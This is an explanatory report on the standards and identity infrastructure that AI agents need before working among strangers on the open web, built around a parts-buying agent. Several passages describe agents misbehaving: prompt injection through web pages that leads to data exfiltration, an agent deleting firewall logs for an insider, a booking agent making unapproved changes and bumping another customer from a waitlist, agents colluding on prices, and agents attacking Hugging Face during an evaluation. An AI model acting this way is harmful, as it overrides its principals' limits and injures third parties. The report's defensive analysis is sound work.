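# Standards and infrastructure needed before AI agents are deployed in shared open environments

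## What open environments are and what agents lack there

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, today usually a large language model, to plan and to act through tools. The model proposes a step, and the software around it turns the proposal into an action, such as a web search or an order, then feeds the result back so that the model can propose the next step. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with the person typing to it, an agent acts on websites, databases and other people's systems. It can also work from loose instructions, whereas older software needed someone to spell out every step.

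In an open environment, agents with different owners meet without a shared authority or agreed rules that bind them all. The public internet is the obvious example, and companies have been cautious about sending agents there. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They found that in mid-2026 companies mainly used agents to help their own staff or to do narrow, strictly limited jobs for customers. Consumers have moved faster. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026, gave people agents that could check in to flights and work through customer-service systems on the open web. In the same month, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases.

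The running example is a firm that needs replacement parts. It gives a purchasing agent a budget of $2,000 and sends it to find sellers, some of which have their own agents on the web to quote prices and take orders. The firm and the sellers have never dealt with each other, and no marketplace mediates between them.

The firm here is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The deployer is whoever runs the agent, which may be the firm itself or a software supplier that rents the agent to the firm. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because the party that gave the instruction may not be able to switch the agent off. Each seller's agent is a counterparty, meaning any agent, service or person that an agent deals with.

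### How the deployer's reach shrinks

Reid and his co-authors at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, wrote their report for the Australian government's industry department. They sort deployments into three levels by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Because the minimum sets the level, even if a company controls nine agents out of ten, the failures it has to plan for depend on the tenth.

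At the first level, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Reid and colleagues describe a company chatbot that receives a contractor's request for a trip to Sydney and passes it on, in a plain-text sentence, to a second agent that books travel. The sentence leaves out the departure airport and the class of seat. The booking agent assumes, as usual, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with fixed fields prevents this, because the booking agent stops and asks when a field is empty. The company owns both agents, so it can make them use the form without anyone else's consent.

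Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or take from a mediator such as a marketplace. In an example from the same paper, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. The negotiation takes days, and in that time someone at the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company can fix its agent for future purchases, but it cannot cancel the sale by itself, because the seller now holds a commitment and may already have set stock aside. It has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would also have helped, but only the marketplace could have provided one for all its traders.

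An open environment has no marketplace to turn to when something goes wrong. Suppose a purchasing agent connects to a product comparison service that it finds in a public directory of tools. If the service skews its results or secretly copies the data that passes through it, no review board can remove the listing and the buyer has nowhere to complain. The deployer controls only its own side of the exchange. It can treat every counterparty as potentially hostile, limit what its agent can do, or stay away. It can also help build the missing institutions, but no firm can build them alone.

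The basis for trust depends on how widely agents operate. A company trusts its own agents because it knows where they came from. Traders in a marketplace trust one another because an operator backs the rules. Reid and colleagues describe trust between strangers on the open web as "verified or absent".

The comparison service is a hypothetical case, and according to the paper, nobody has yet observed agents capturing or rewriting shared infrastructure at scale. Much of the paper's evidence on open environments comes from simulations and small experiments. The loss of reach, however, follows from who owns which system, so it does not depend on those forecasts and would occur even if every agent worked perfectly.

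They write that an organisation enters an open environment by choosing to operate there, whatever its agents are capable of, but this claim needs a qualification, which they partly supply. They warn that a firm may build a customer-service agent for human customers, treat it as a system under its sole control, and then find that some customers send their own agents. The firm has no reliable way to make those agents identify themselves. It chose to open a public service but may never have decided to deal with strangers' agents, so a deployer that relies on its own intentions to tell which level it is on can misjudge it.

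### Safeguards outside the agent

A company that owns both ends of an exchange can require whatever forms, logs and limits it wants, but strangers in an open environment have to build the equivalent together. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed the concept of agent infrastructure and identified three functions for it. The term means shared systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with each other and the world.

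| Function | What it includes | What it could do for the parts order |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing actions and properties to an agent, its user or another party | Identity binding (a verifiable link between an agent and the person or organisation that answers for it); certification; identifiers for individual running agents | Let the seller trace the order to the firm |
| Shaping interactions | Separate channels for agent traffic; oversight layers, through which a person or a monitoring program can stop an action; communication protocols; commitment devices such as escrow | Hold the money until the parts arrive |
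| Detecting and remedying harm | Incident reporting; rollbacks, which void or undo an action | Cancel an order for 400 brackets when the firm wanted 40 |

Developers already put a lot of work into training agents to follow instructions and trying to harden them against manipulation. Chan and colleagues consider that work useful but insufficient. The argument for adding safeguards outside the agent has a weaker and a stronger version.

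The weaker form of the argument is that work on the agents themselves may fail. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan gave two ways this could happen. Training may not carry over to situations the developers never foresaw, which is likely enough when an agent spends a long time among unfamiliar systems. Companies under competitive pressure may also release agents before they are safe. He therefore called infrastructure a backup plan. The strength of this argument depends on how good one expects training to become.

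The stronger form holds even if training is perfect. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that alignment techniques (methods for making an agent behave as intended) cannot by their nature assure a counterparty that a human will be held accountable if a user orders an agent to break the law. An agent that follows instructions perfectly will also follow a fraudster's instructions. The seller of the parts also cannot see how the purchasing agent was trained, and has to decide whether to ship based on the message it receives.

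Outside safeguards could work because an agent has to act on something. To swindle a person, it must reach that person, hold a conversation and get money moved. Chan concluded that if everyone refused to deal with such an agent, it would have no effect on the world. The usual comparison is to road safety, where societies train drivers and also build roundabouts because even trained drivers make mistakes.

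In *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, a podcast interview from before the paper came out, Chan told Filan that he wanted infrastructure as an extra layer. He did not claim that it guards against more dangers than work on the agent does. Filan extended the road comparison by distinguishing bright lane markings, speed bumps and licence plates. Lane markings help drivers who want to drive well. Speed bumps slow everyone, and Chan likened them to the limits that websites already set on how many requests a visitor may send. Licence plates are also useful against bad drivers, and Chan thought the same of identification for agents, since others can then decline to deal with the bad ones. That is a fair reason to build identification first.

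The refusal argument, however, works only if nearly everyone refuses unidentified agents, because a swindler needs only one victim. Sellers have little incentive to refuse until most others do, since they would lose those agents' orders to rivals that accept them. Chan himself called enforcement an open question. He suggested that websites could adapt their anti-bot software to block any agent without a valid identifier. Chan and colleagues say the effectiveness of this approach depends on whether the software can tell agents from people and from ordinary programs.

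Agent infrastructure also has a limit that better engineering would not remove. The same paper describes this infrastructure as "a platform for policies and norms" and says that it is not a complete solution. An identity link can show which firm sent an agent, but contracts, courts and legislators have to settle how a loss should be divided among that firm, its software supplier and the seller.

### Why a specification is not yet a protection

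People who discuss this field often mean different things when they say a safeguard "exists". A protocol is a set of rules by which two systems exchange messages. A standard is a published, agreed specification that independent builders can follow so that their systems work together or meet a common requirement. Many protocols, but not all, become standards. A working service is one that somebody runs, with machines, staff, a budget and a procedure for handling mistakes. Adoption means that the parties who matter use the service and notice when a counterparty does not.

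The web shows how these fit together. HTTPS, a protocol with a public specification, protects the connection between a browser and a website. To use it, a site needs a certificate from an authority that browsers trust. Let's Encrypt set up such an authority and, according to Reid and colleagues, became near-universal because it was free and automatic. Browsers now warn users about sites without HTTPS, and these warnings would be worthless without the authority behind them.

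The same paper finds that the standards for digital identifiers and signed credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted issuer stands behind credentials for agents, and nobody has both the standing and the funding to become one. Suppose the purchasing agent presents a credential that follows the specification exactly but is signed by an issuer the seller has never heard of. The seller's software can confirm that the signature is genuine, but the seller learns nothing about the firm from that, since a thief could set up an issuer too. Two companies that already know each other could agree to accept each other's credentials and get some use out of the standard, but it doesn't protect strangers without a trusted issuer.

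Some safeguards don't have this problem. Requiring the firm's approval for every order above $500 helps the firm even if no other company does the same. But an identifier is useful only where sellers recognise it, and a common language only where both sides use it. A buyer who hears that agent software supports a standard therefore still needs to find out who runs the service on the other end and which sellers accept it.

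Wide adoption also doesn't prove that a protocol is safe. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which routes they can offer, but the original protocol gives them no way to verify each other's announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube inside the country accidentally sent out routing information that brought the site down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it. Chan and colleagues use the case as a warning about lock-in. A party that leaves a common protocol early may lose traffic, and it benefits only after enough others have left as well. If agents settle on a weak protocol in the next few years, the sellers in the parts example may have to keep using it for a long time.

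### What the seller has to find out

Suppose the purchasing agent has compared several quotes and sends one seller an order for 40 brackets at $1,850, with delivery on Thursday. If buyer and seller were two departments of one company, the seller could find what it needs to know in the company's records. In a marketplace, the operator would vouch for the buyer. Here the seller has only the message and whatever evidence comes with it, and it must establish four things before it ships the order.

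- Who sent it? The order carries the firm's name, but anyone can type a name. The seller needs a link to a real firm that it can check for itself.
- What may it do? The $2,000 limit sits in the firm's own system. The seller needs to know that the agent can commit the firm to this order, and that the firm has not lowered or withdrawn the authority since the agent set out, as the buyer of server hardware did.
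- Can it be trusted? A genuine agent with genuine authority may still misread a part number, or act on instructions that somebody hid in a web page it visited. A record of past dealings would help, provided that one party did not write it under many false names.
- Who pays if it goes wrong? An AI agent is not a legal entity, so a person or a company has to bear the loss. Knowing who sent the agent gives the seller someone to pursue, which is less than a promise of payment.

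The firm faces the same four questions about every seller's agent, and it has to answer them before it parts with the money.

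## Deciding what must be in place for a given use

A seller needs good evidence before it ships parts to a stranger, but this requirement doesn't affect an agent that only reads price lists. The firm therefore has to establish what its agent will be able to do before it can tell which safeguards are missing. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate and fewer controls where the possible harm is minor, so the same kind of failure can call for very different measures in two deployments.

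### Listing actions and losses

The firm can work through five steps before it chooses a product or signs a contract.

1. List every action that the agent's tools and permissions allow.
2. Write down the worst loss that each action could cause.
3. Find out whether anyone can undo the action, and how quickly they would have to act.
4. Name the party that would bear the loss.
5. Check whether the firm knows the counterparties and could reach them afterwards.

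The list in the first step has to cover everything the agent can do, which is often more than its job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches. Its owner has given it write access across the file system. A malicious insider with no special IT rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. A list that included only installing patches would have left out the agent's ability to delete logs.

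For the second and third steps, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates what makes a failure worse from what makes it more likely. A failure does more damage if the agent can see confidential data, reach outside systems, or change records as well as read them. It also does more damage if it commits the firm to something, such as a sale, than if it is easy to correct, such as a meeting booked for the wrong day. Failure becomes more likely when the agent chooses its own steps, when the task is complex, or when the agent reads material from the open web, where anybody can plant instructions.

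Among strangers, the likelihood of a loss is much harder to estimate than the worst possible loss. Reid and colleagues point out that one example is enough to prove that an agent has some ability, but no test can prove that a counterparty's agent lacks an ability its owner wants to hide. Tests also go out of date, since a booking agent that did well against a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later. The firm can work out most of the worst possible loss from its own permissions and budget, so it makes sense to start with that.

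The fourth step is easy to forget. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant used to book gym classes. The agent reserved classes outside the permitted period by making unapproved changes in the booking system. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. A firm that considered only its own potential losses would have approved this agent, because the harm fell on someone else.

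Dayos, a Singapore automation company, did something close to the first three steps before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos could leave out the last two steps because the requests came from inside the company, but a firm that deals with strangers needs both.

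### Staying out, restricting the agent or relying on others

Reid and colleagues see three choices for the firm once it has the list. It can stay out of open environments, tightly restrict what its agent may do there, or deploy a general-purpose agent that relies on shared infrastructure to establish trust.

A firm that stays out of open environments buys from suppliers it knows, or through a marketplace whose operator enforces rules. It gets no quotes from other sellers, one of which may be the only one that still stocks a discontinued part. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would have the firm first ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. Simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

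A restricted agent has few tools, a narrow goal and a fixed procedure. Reid and colleagues give the examples of a service desk that helps customers choose from a catalogue and an agent that turns submitted claims documents into structured data. Such agents can deal with strangers and strangers' agents because a hostile visitor can make them do very little. Testers can check this by playing a hostile counterparty. They can also take the place of the agent's own model and try to break out of its limits, which shows how much damage would follow if the model failed completely. However, a restricted agent cannot handle cases its procedure does not cover. A restricted purchasing agent, for example, could fill in an order form but could not discuss with a seller whether a slightly different bracket would do.

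Relying on shared infrastructure keeps that flexibility. The agent has to connect to services it can trust, find other agents that follow the same standards, and verify that they do. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate side by side. The firm then depends on services that are mostly immature and vulnerable to attack, and its agent can establish trust only with parties that have joined. Payment services have advanced furthest. Mastercard's service lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase, and Visa and Stripe launched comparable services over the same period. These services give the seller some help, but the buyer still cannot tell whether the parts exist.

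A firm can combine the last two choices, although Reid and colleagues describe them as leading to opposite designs. It can give its agent a fixed procedure and a small budget, and also have the agent check sellers' credentials wherever they exist.

Whichever design the firm picks, Reid and colleagues advise it to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. The firm cannot see the other agent's incentives or tell whom it acts for, whether somebody has tampered with it, or even whether it is an AI. Good behaviour is weak evidence because it takes many dealings to establish and a swindler can behave well on purpose, for instance by honouring three small orders and then disappearing with the money for the fourth.

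Agents also seem to be poor judges of deception. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In a separate experiment, a single persuasive hostile agent lowered the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points. Games and debates differ from an order for brackets, and newer models may be better at detecting lies, but they may also be better at lying. The missing information is a stronger reason for distrust than these scores.

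A firm can deal with counterparties it distrusts by deciding in advance which ones its agent may engage, for what stakes, after what checks, and when the agent must withdraw. The agent treats whatever an outside tool returns as data, and strips out or quarantines anything that looks like an instruction. These precautions are necessary even where shared infrastructure works well, because a seller with a verified identity can still be dishonest.

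### A table of requirements

Reid and colleagues prescribe no particular set of controls, and Chan and colleagues take no position on which infrastructure should come first. The table below is an original proposal that no standards body has adopted. It covers six functions: identity, records, an emergency stop, delegation, certification and reputation. Delegation means that a principal grants limited authority to an agent. Certification is a statement by an identified party that an agent has met a stated requirement, and reputation means reports of past dealings.

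A function is essential if a firm should not deploy an agent without it, useful if it reduces losses but something else can take its place, and unnecessary if it costs more than it is worth. Which column applies depends on the most serious action that the agent's permissions allow.

| Function | Reading public pages | Sending messages or posting | Spending up to a limit | Irreversible or safety-critical acts |
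|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unnecessary: reading commits nobody | Useful: recipients can trace fraud, but some senders need anonymity | Essential: each side needs someone to pursue | Essential: someone must answer for a loss that nobody can reverse |
| Delegation | Essential: a read-only permission keeps the agent in this column | Essential: the firm sets whom the agent may write to, and about what | Essential: the seller must be able to check the agent's authority | Essential: authority should cover one named act at a time |
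| Certification | Unnecessary: a person can check the result | Useful: mainly where messages carry confidential data | Useful: the limit already caps the loss | Essential: testing has to come first, as no remedy comes later |
| Reputation | Unnecessary: the firm can compare several pages | Useful: recipients can filter out spammers | Useful: it helps in choosing sellers, but a swindler can fake it | Useful: a clean history is weak evidence about a rare disaster |
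| Records | Useful: they show where a wrong price came from | Essential: the firm must see what went out in its name | Essential: a dispute turns on who agreed to what | Essential: investigators need records that neither side can alter |
| Emergency stop | Useful: a cap on requests protects small sites | Essential: an agent can send thousands of messages before anyone notices | Essential: the firm must be able to freeze payment | Essential: but a person must also approve the act beforehand |

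The effect of an action matters more than its form, so an email that accepts a quote counts as spending. Delegation is essential in every column, but the requirement increases from a setting the firm can make alone to proof that a stranger can check.

Identity is optional for messages because requiring names also causes harm. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can endanger people, hinder whistleblowers and discourage new ideas, and they conclude that identity binding may not suit every use. Binding can also be partial. An intermediary can hold the name and release it only for legal action, or the recipient can learn only that a real person is responsible.

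Certification is essential only in the last column. Chan and colleagues expect demand for it to vary with the stakes and to be high in government and in regulated fields such as health. They also caution that certificates can create a false sense of security when nobody can verify the certified property. For some irreversible acts, a reliable certificate may therefore be unavailable, and the firm should not let the agent perform them.

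An emergency stop can't help once an irreversible action is complete, so the last column adds approval beforehand. IMDA recommends a human checkpoint before actions such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring approval from several agents when stakes are moderate, and from a person as well when stakes are high. Agents built on the same model may share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent approvals.

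### Two versions of the purchasing agent

If the purchasing agent only compares prices, it belongs in the first column, provided that the firm gives it read-only permission, keeps confidential files out of its reach and has an employee place the order. Hidden instructions on a seller's page may tell the agent to send out confidential data, which it can do just by including the data in a request to a web address. With those limits, the worst likely result is a bad recommendation, which the employee can catch before spending anything. The firm needs no outside service to set these limits, so it can start at once. If the agent also writes to sellers to ask for quotes, it moves to the second column, and the firm must keep copies of its messages and be able to stop the agent.

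The other version may spend $2,000 with sellers that the firm has never dealt with. The firm can keep records, freeze payment and set the agent's authority by itself, though a seller needs some way to check that authority. Identity is the main obstacle. No widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists, so for now people have to do the checking. An employee can look up each new seller in a company register, ring a published telephone number and approve the first order, and the firm can pay by a method that has a dispute process. If nobody has time for that, the agent should pass its preferred quote to a person instead of ordering. Either way, the firm buys more slowly and has fewer sellers to choose from.

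The $2,000 limit also has to apply to the total across orders. If it applies only to each order separately, ten orders in an afternoon could put $20,000 at risk. Money is also only one of the stakes. If the 40 brackets hold the safety guard on a press, the wrong grade of steel could injure somebody, so the order belongs in the last column even though it costs only $1,850.

### Does "safe" need a fixed threshold?

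"Safe" has no fixed threshold, so a critic could say that any list of requirements is arbitrary and that a cautious one will block harmless uses. IMDA accepts that some risk always remains and leaves each organisation to judge whether it is tolerable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give simpler advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but someone still has to decide whether losing $2,000 is a low risk for a firm of this size.

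A firm does not need a universal threshold to see that releasing a payment calls for different safeguards from reading a price list. If requirements rise with the stakes, low-stakes uses face very few of them, which addresses most of the concern about burdening harmless uses. Dayos kept only a tenth of its requests away from the agent. This is limited evidence because the work was internal, and the published account includes a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates.

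Rising requirements do not settle who decides what risk is tolerable when someone else would bear the loss. The gym user, for example, might have been willing to risk another customer's place on the waiting list.

They also miss harm that builds up from acts that each look harmless. Suppose 5,000 firms send price-comparing agents to the same small seller every hour. Each agent belongs in the first column, but together they could take the seller's site offline. IMDA notes that pricing agents from different companies could also watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this with ordinary pricing algorithms and are now studying it with agents built on language models.

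Reid and colleagues observe that in such cases there may be no decisive contributor for the injured party to pursue, and in an open environment there is no platform between the agents to detect the pattern. Stricter requirements for each agent would do little to solve this problem. Somebody would have to monitor the whole population of agents, and the infrastructure for that does not exist.

### Signs of a bad decision

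A decision that was sound at launch can become unsound later, even if nobody changes it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments, although nobody ever decided to trust that tool with payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

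The parts firm would drift the same way if somebody saved a company card in the price-comparing agent for convenience, or raised the budget to $5,000 on a settings page that nobody reviews. The firm should repeat the five steps whenever the tools, the budget, the model or the kind of counterparty changes. An organisation can still widen an agent's scope openly. The same guidance recommends phased deployment, in which an organisation expands or cuts back access according to how the agent performs, and Dayos plans to reconsider its forbidden tier as safeguards prove effective in practice.

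Another warning sign is a control that depends on a service nobody runs. A deployment plan might have the agent reject sellers with a poor reputation, or rely on a halt that spreads across platforms when an agent misbehaves. Reid and colleagues found no deployed reputation system that both resists false identities and corrects for language models' tendency to overweight praise. They also found that no standards body had brought operators together to build such a halt.

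A reviewer can test each control in the plan by asking who operates the service behind it and what the agent does when that service doesn't respond. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. If the purchasing agent would buy without a response, the firm has no control at that point, even if the plan lists one.

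## Identifying an agent and who answers for it

Before a seller ships parts to a stranger whose purchasing agent ordered them, it has to connect the order to somebody who will pay. Engineers usually call this identifying the agent, but at least four things about an agent can be identified, and an identifier for one may be useless to a seller who needs another.

### What an identifier can name

Suppose the parts firm rents its purchasing agent from a software supplier that serves 300 customers with the same product.

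- The running instance is one process on one server, working on one order. If it starts sending duplicates, its name lets the supplier stop it and leave the others running.
- The software and model version is what all 300 customers share. Its name is useful when somebody finds a flaw in a release and sellers want to know which orders it affected.
- The deployer is the supplier, which can switch the agent off.
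- The principal is the parts firm, which owes the money.

A seller that ships on credit most needs to know who the agent's principal is. An identity binding therefore has to lead to a person or a company, which a serial number for the software does not do.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides the subject slightly differently, into the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions and tools), the workload (a running process), and the authority that a person or company has delegated. It warns that people who confuse these choose the wrong tools. A fingerprint of the model file, for example, is the same for every firm that runs the model. A certificate for a process confirms where the software runs, but not what instructions it has received. Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but a card doesn't prove that the model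 now running is the one it describes.

The right identifier depends on why somebody wants one. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists liability, better service, security and commercial interest as reasons. A seller that wants to offer agents a plain price file needs to know only that the visitor is software. A seller with a dispute over $1,850 needs a company name. Flanagan adds that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it, and that a service may not need to identify the agent at all. For example, the purchasing agent might start a second agent to compare freight rates, and the carrier's website could quote a rate without learning anything about either agent.

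Many organisations avoid these choices by letting the agent use an employee's login. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules this out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), because nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's, and the agent can reach everything the employee can. He would give every agent its own identity. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the whole business, so it would use only that identity. An agent that changes servers for a particular engineer would also carry the engineer's identity, and the logs would show both. The purchasing agent would likewise carry a buyer's identity if a buyer in the firm starts each order.

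In August 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also warned that sharing credentials undermines accountability. The practice is common. According to Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are secret strings that software sends to gain access, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* gives 46% for shared keys, from a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders by the software company Gravitee. The two figures are so close that they may come from the same survey, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

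### Copies, short lives and updates

Identity systems for people depend on each person having one body that lasts for decades. A passport office can compare a face with a photograph and refuse to issue a second passport under another name. An agent's operator, however, can copy its model, instructions and key, and have a thousand agents presenting the same credential within minutes. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that an instance is unique unless its credential is tied to particular hardware.

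Agents can also be too short-lived for the usual enrolment process. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, set out to extend its list of identity risks to agents and found that it needed a separate one. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the head of its working group, John Fiske, points out that an agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely and that no standard process exists for issuing its credentials. An enrolment that takes two days is no use to an agent that finishes its job in 40 seconds. If the credential still works after the agent is gone, an intruder can use it. Checking for this by hand is hard because companies have so many software identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million of them, which outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1.

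Updates cause what Kantara calls identity drift, in which an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same. If the supplier replaces the model, the purchasing agent keeps its name and credential but may handle a seller's counter-offer differently. Even without an update, the same model can give different answers to the same input. A check on an agent is therefore a less reliable guide to its later behavior than a check on a person.

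Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity for agents must be designed from first principles, and that loosening the systems made for people won't work. However, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said at an industry conference that the specialists who had advised NIST were divided but that most wanted to evolve existing standards, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

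The larger camp has the better case for the seller's purposes. The parts firm remains the same firm when its agent is copied, shut down or updated, and if every copy's orders bind that firm, it doesn't matter to the seller which copy it dealt with. Otsuka and colleagues' argument is much stronger for questions about conduct, such as whether an agent that passed a test last month is still the same agent.

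### Names that anyone can type

Websites commonly recognise automated visitors by a line of text in each request that names the software. Whoever writes the software chooses this text, so a scammer can use the name of a well-known company's agent to get into sites that allow that agent. Some operators publish the network addresses their agents use, which helps unless the agents run on shared cloud servers or customers' own computers.

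In a test by DataDome, spoofed agent identities got through on roughly 80% of sites, according to Biometric Update. DataDome sells bot-detection software, so it gains from an alarming result. Biometric Update doesn't report how many sites DataDome tested, how it chose them or what counted as getting through. That definition matters because letting a false agent read a public price list does almost no harm, while letting it into a customer's account may do a lot. The figure supports the claim that many sites do not check agents' names, but it doesn't show how many of a seller's visitors are impostors or what they cost.

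Agents can also pose as people. Fiske counts this among the biggest risks and says it is already happening, but the incident he cites involved agents using working credentials they had found, not impersonating people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Checking whether the credentials were genuine would not have stopped them. Better identification helps against false identities but does much less to prevent the misuse of valid credentials.

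### How a signed web request works

Web Bot Auth is a proposal to replace the typed name with a digital signature. An operator creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot make one. An exchange between the purchasing agent and a seller's website has four steps.

1. Key publication: the agent's operator puts its public keys in a file at a fixed place on its own web domain.
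2. Signing: the software around the agent signs selected parts of the request. These include at least the name of the site it is visiting, along with the time of signing and an expiry time. It attaches the signature, a label for the key and, usually, the location of the key file.
3. Lookup: the seller's site, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the key file over HTTPS. It can keep a copy for later visits.
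4. Verification: the site reconstructs the signed text from the request it received, checks the signature against the public key and rejects anything out of date. It then applies its own policy on visitors from that domain.

A valid signature proves that the sender could use a private key whose matching public key is published on a particular domain. This improves on a typed name because an impostor can't convincingly claim to come from a well-known company without stealing that company's key.

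A valid signature does not prove who owns the domain where the key is published. A fraudster can register a name that resembles the parts firm's, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. A signature also may not identify the principal. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and those signatures lead to OpenAI's domain no matter which customer the agent is acting for. If the software supplier in the example signs for all 300 customers with one key, the seller can identify the deployer but has to get the parts firm's name some other way.

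The signature may also not cover the order itself. The required minimum covers the site's name but not the message body, so an intermediary could change 40 brackets to 400 without invalidating the signature. The signer can prevent this by including a fingerprint of the body in the signed parts. Someone who copies a signed request may be able to resend it to the same site before it expires, unless the site records the one-time numbers it has already received. A valid signature also doesn't show whether a genuine agent is acting on hidden instructions from a web page.

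A missing signature proves even less, because the visitor may be a person, an honest agent whose operator hasn't adopted the scheme, or an agent avoiding identification.

The underlying signing method, HTTP Message Signatures, has been a published standard since 2024. The parts specific to agents have circulated as drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF formed a working group on these parts in 2025. Drafts can change in ways that break existing software, so a firm that builds on one should name the version in its contract with the supplier and budget for an update.

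### Other credentials and what speaks for them

Web Bot Auth ties a request to a domain. Other systems tie it to a process, a set of signed claims or a registered company.

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running software, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. When a process starts, SPIRE checks facts about it, such as which machine it runs on, and then issues it a short-lived certificate. This suits agents that start and stop often, because nobody has to enrol each process by hand. An IETF working group called WIMSE is developing ways to carry such identities across different systems. Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards and guidance documents for use with agents and considered only the entry for SPIFFE and WIMSE ready for production, but they said it is limited because it "authenticates the container and not the content". A firm can use it today to tell its own agents apart.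 A seller dealing with another firm's agent gains little from it unless the two companies have already agreed to accept each other's certificates.

Verifiable credentials work more like a reference letter. An issuer, say a bank, checks the parts firm and signs a statement about it. The firm keeps the statement in a digital wallet, and its agent presents it to the seller, who can check the bank's signature without contacting the bank. The firm can identify itself with a decentralised identifier, a name that leads to its public keys and that it can create without a central registry. Anybody can create any number of these identifiers, so an identifier alone shows only that the same party has come back, and the bank's statement is needed to link it to a real firm.

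The advantage of this approach is that one wallet can hold a company's registration, the agent's spending authority and a test result. SpruceID, which sells such technology, recommends that agents carry a wallet of signed policies that can be inspected to see what they may do. According to Biometric Update, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin built a prototype in which agents from different organisations used these credentials to establish trust. There is less commercial evidence. Indicio, a credential company in Seattle, has demonstrated an agent checking a person's credential, but still only plans to have two agents check each other.

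The vLEI is a signed, machine-readable version of the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that many financial firms and their corporate customers already have. The code leads to a public record of the company's name and registration. The foundation that oversees these codes created the vLEI and authorises issuers, which check a company and give it a credential. The company can then have credentials issued to people who act for it. This comes closest to answering the seller's question, because somebody has checked the buyer against an official register. The drawbacks are that the firm has to obtain and renew the code, a private individual with no business has no use for one, and fewer tools support the credential's technical format.

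These systems can work together. A vLEI or a bank's credential could establish that the parts firm exists, and the firm could sign a statement that a key belongs to its purchasing agent. The agent could then sign its web requests with that key, while SPIFFE keeps track of the running copies inside the supplier's data centre. Each link uses known techniques, but a seller's software has to support all of them, and if any link fails, the seller is left with a valid signature that it can't trace to a responsible party.

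### NIST's design tenets

NIST has described what an identity system for agents should achieve, whichever credentials it uses. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked how an organisation might identify its agents and what information an identity should contain. The paper drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles that draw on those responses.

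Under NIST's principles, every agent has its own accountable identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The parts firm therefore could not let its agent use a borrowed login, and it would have to record which employee started the order.

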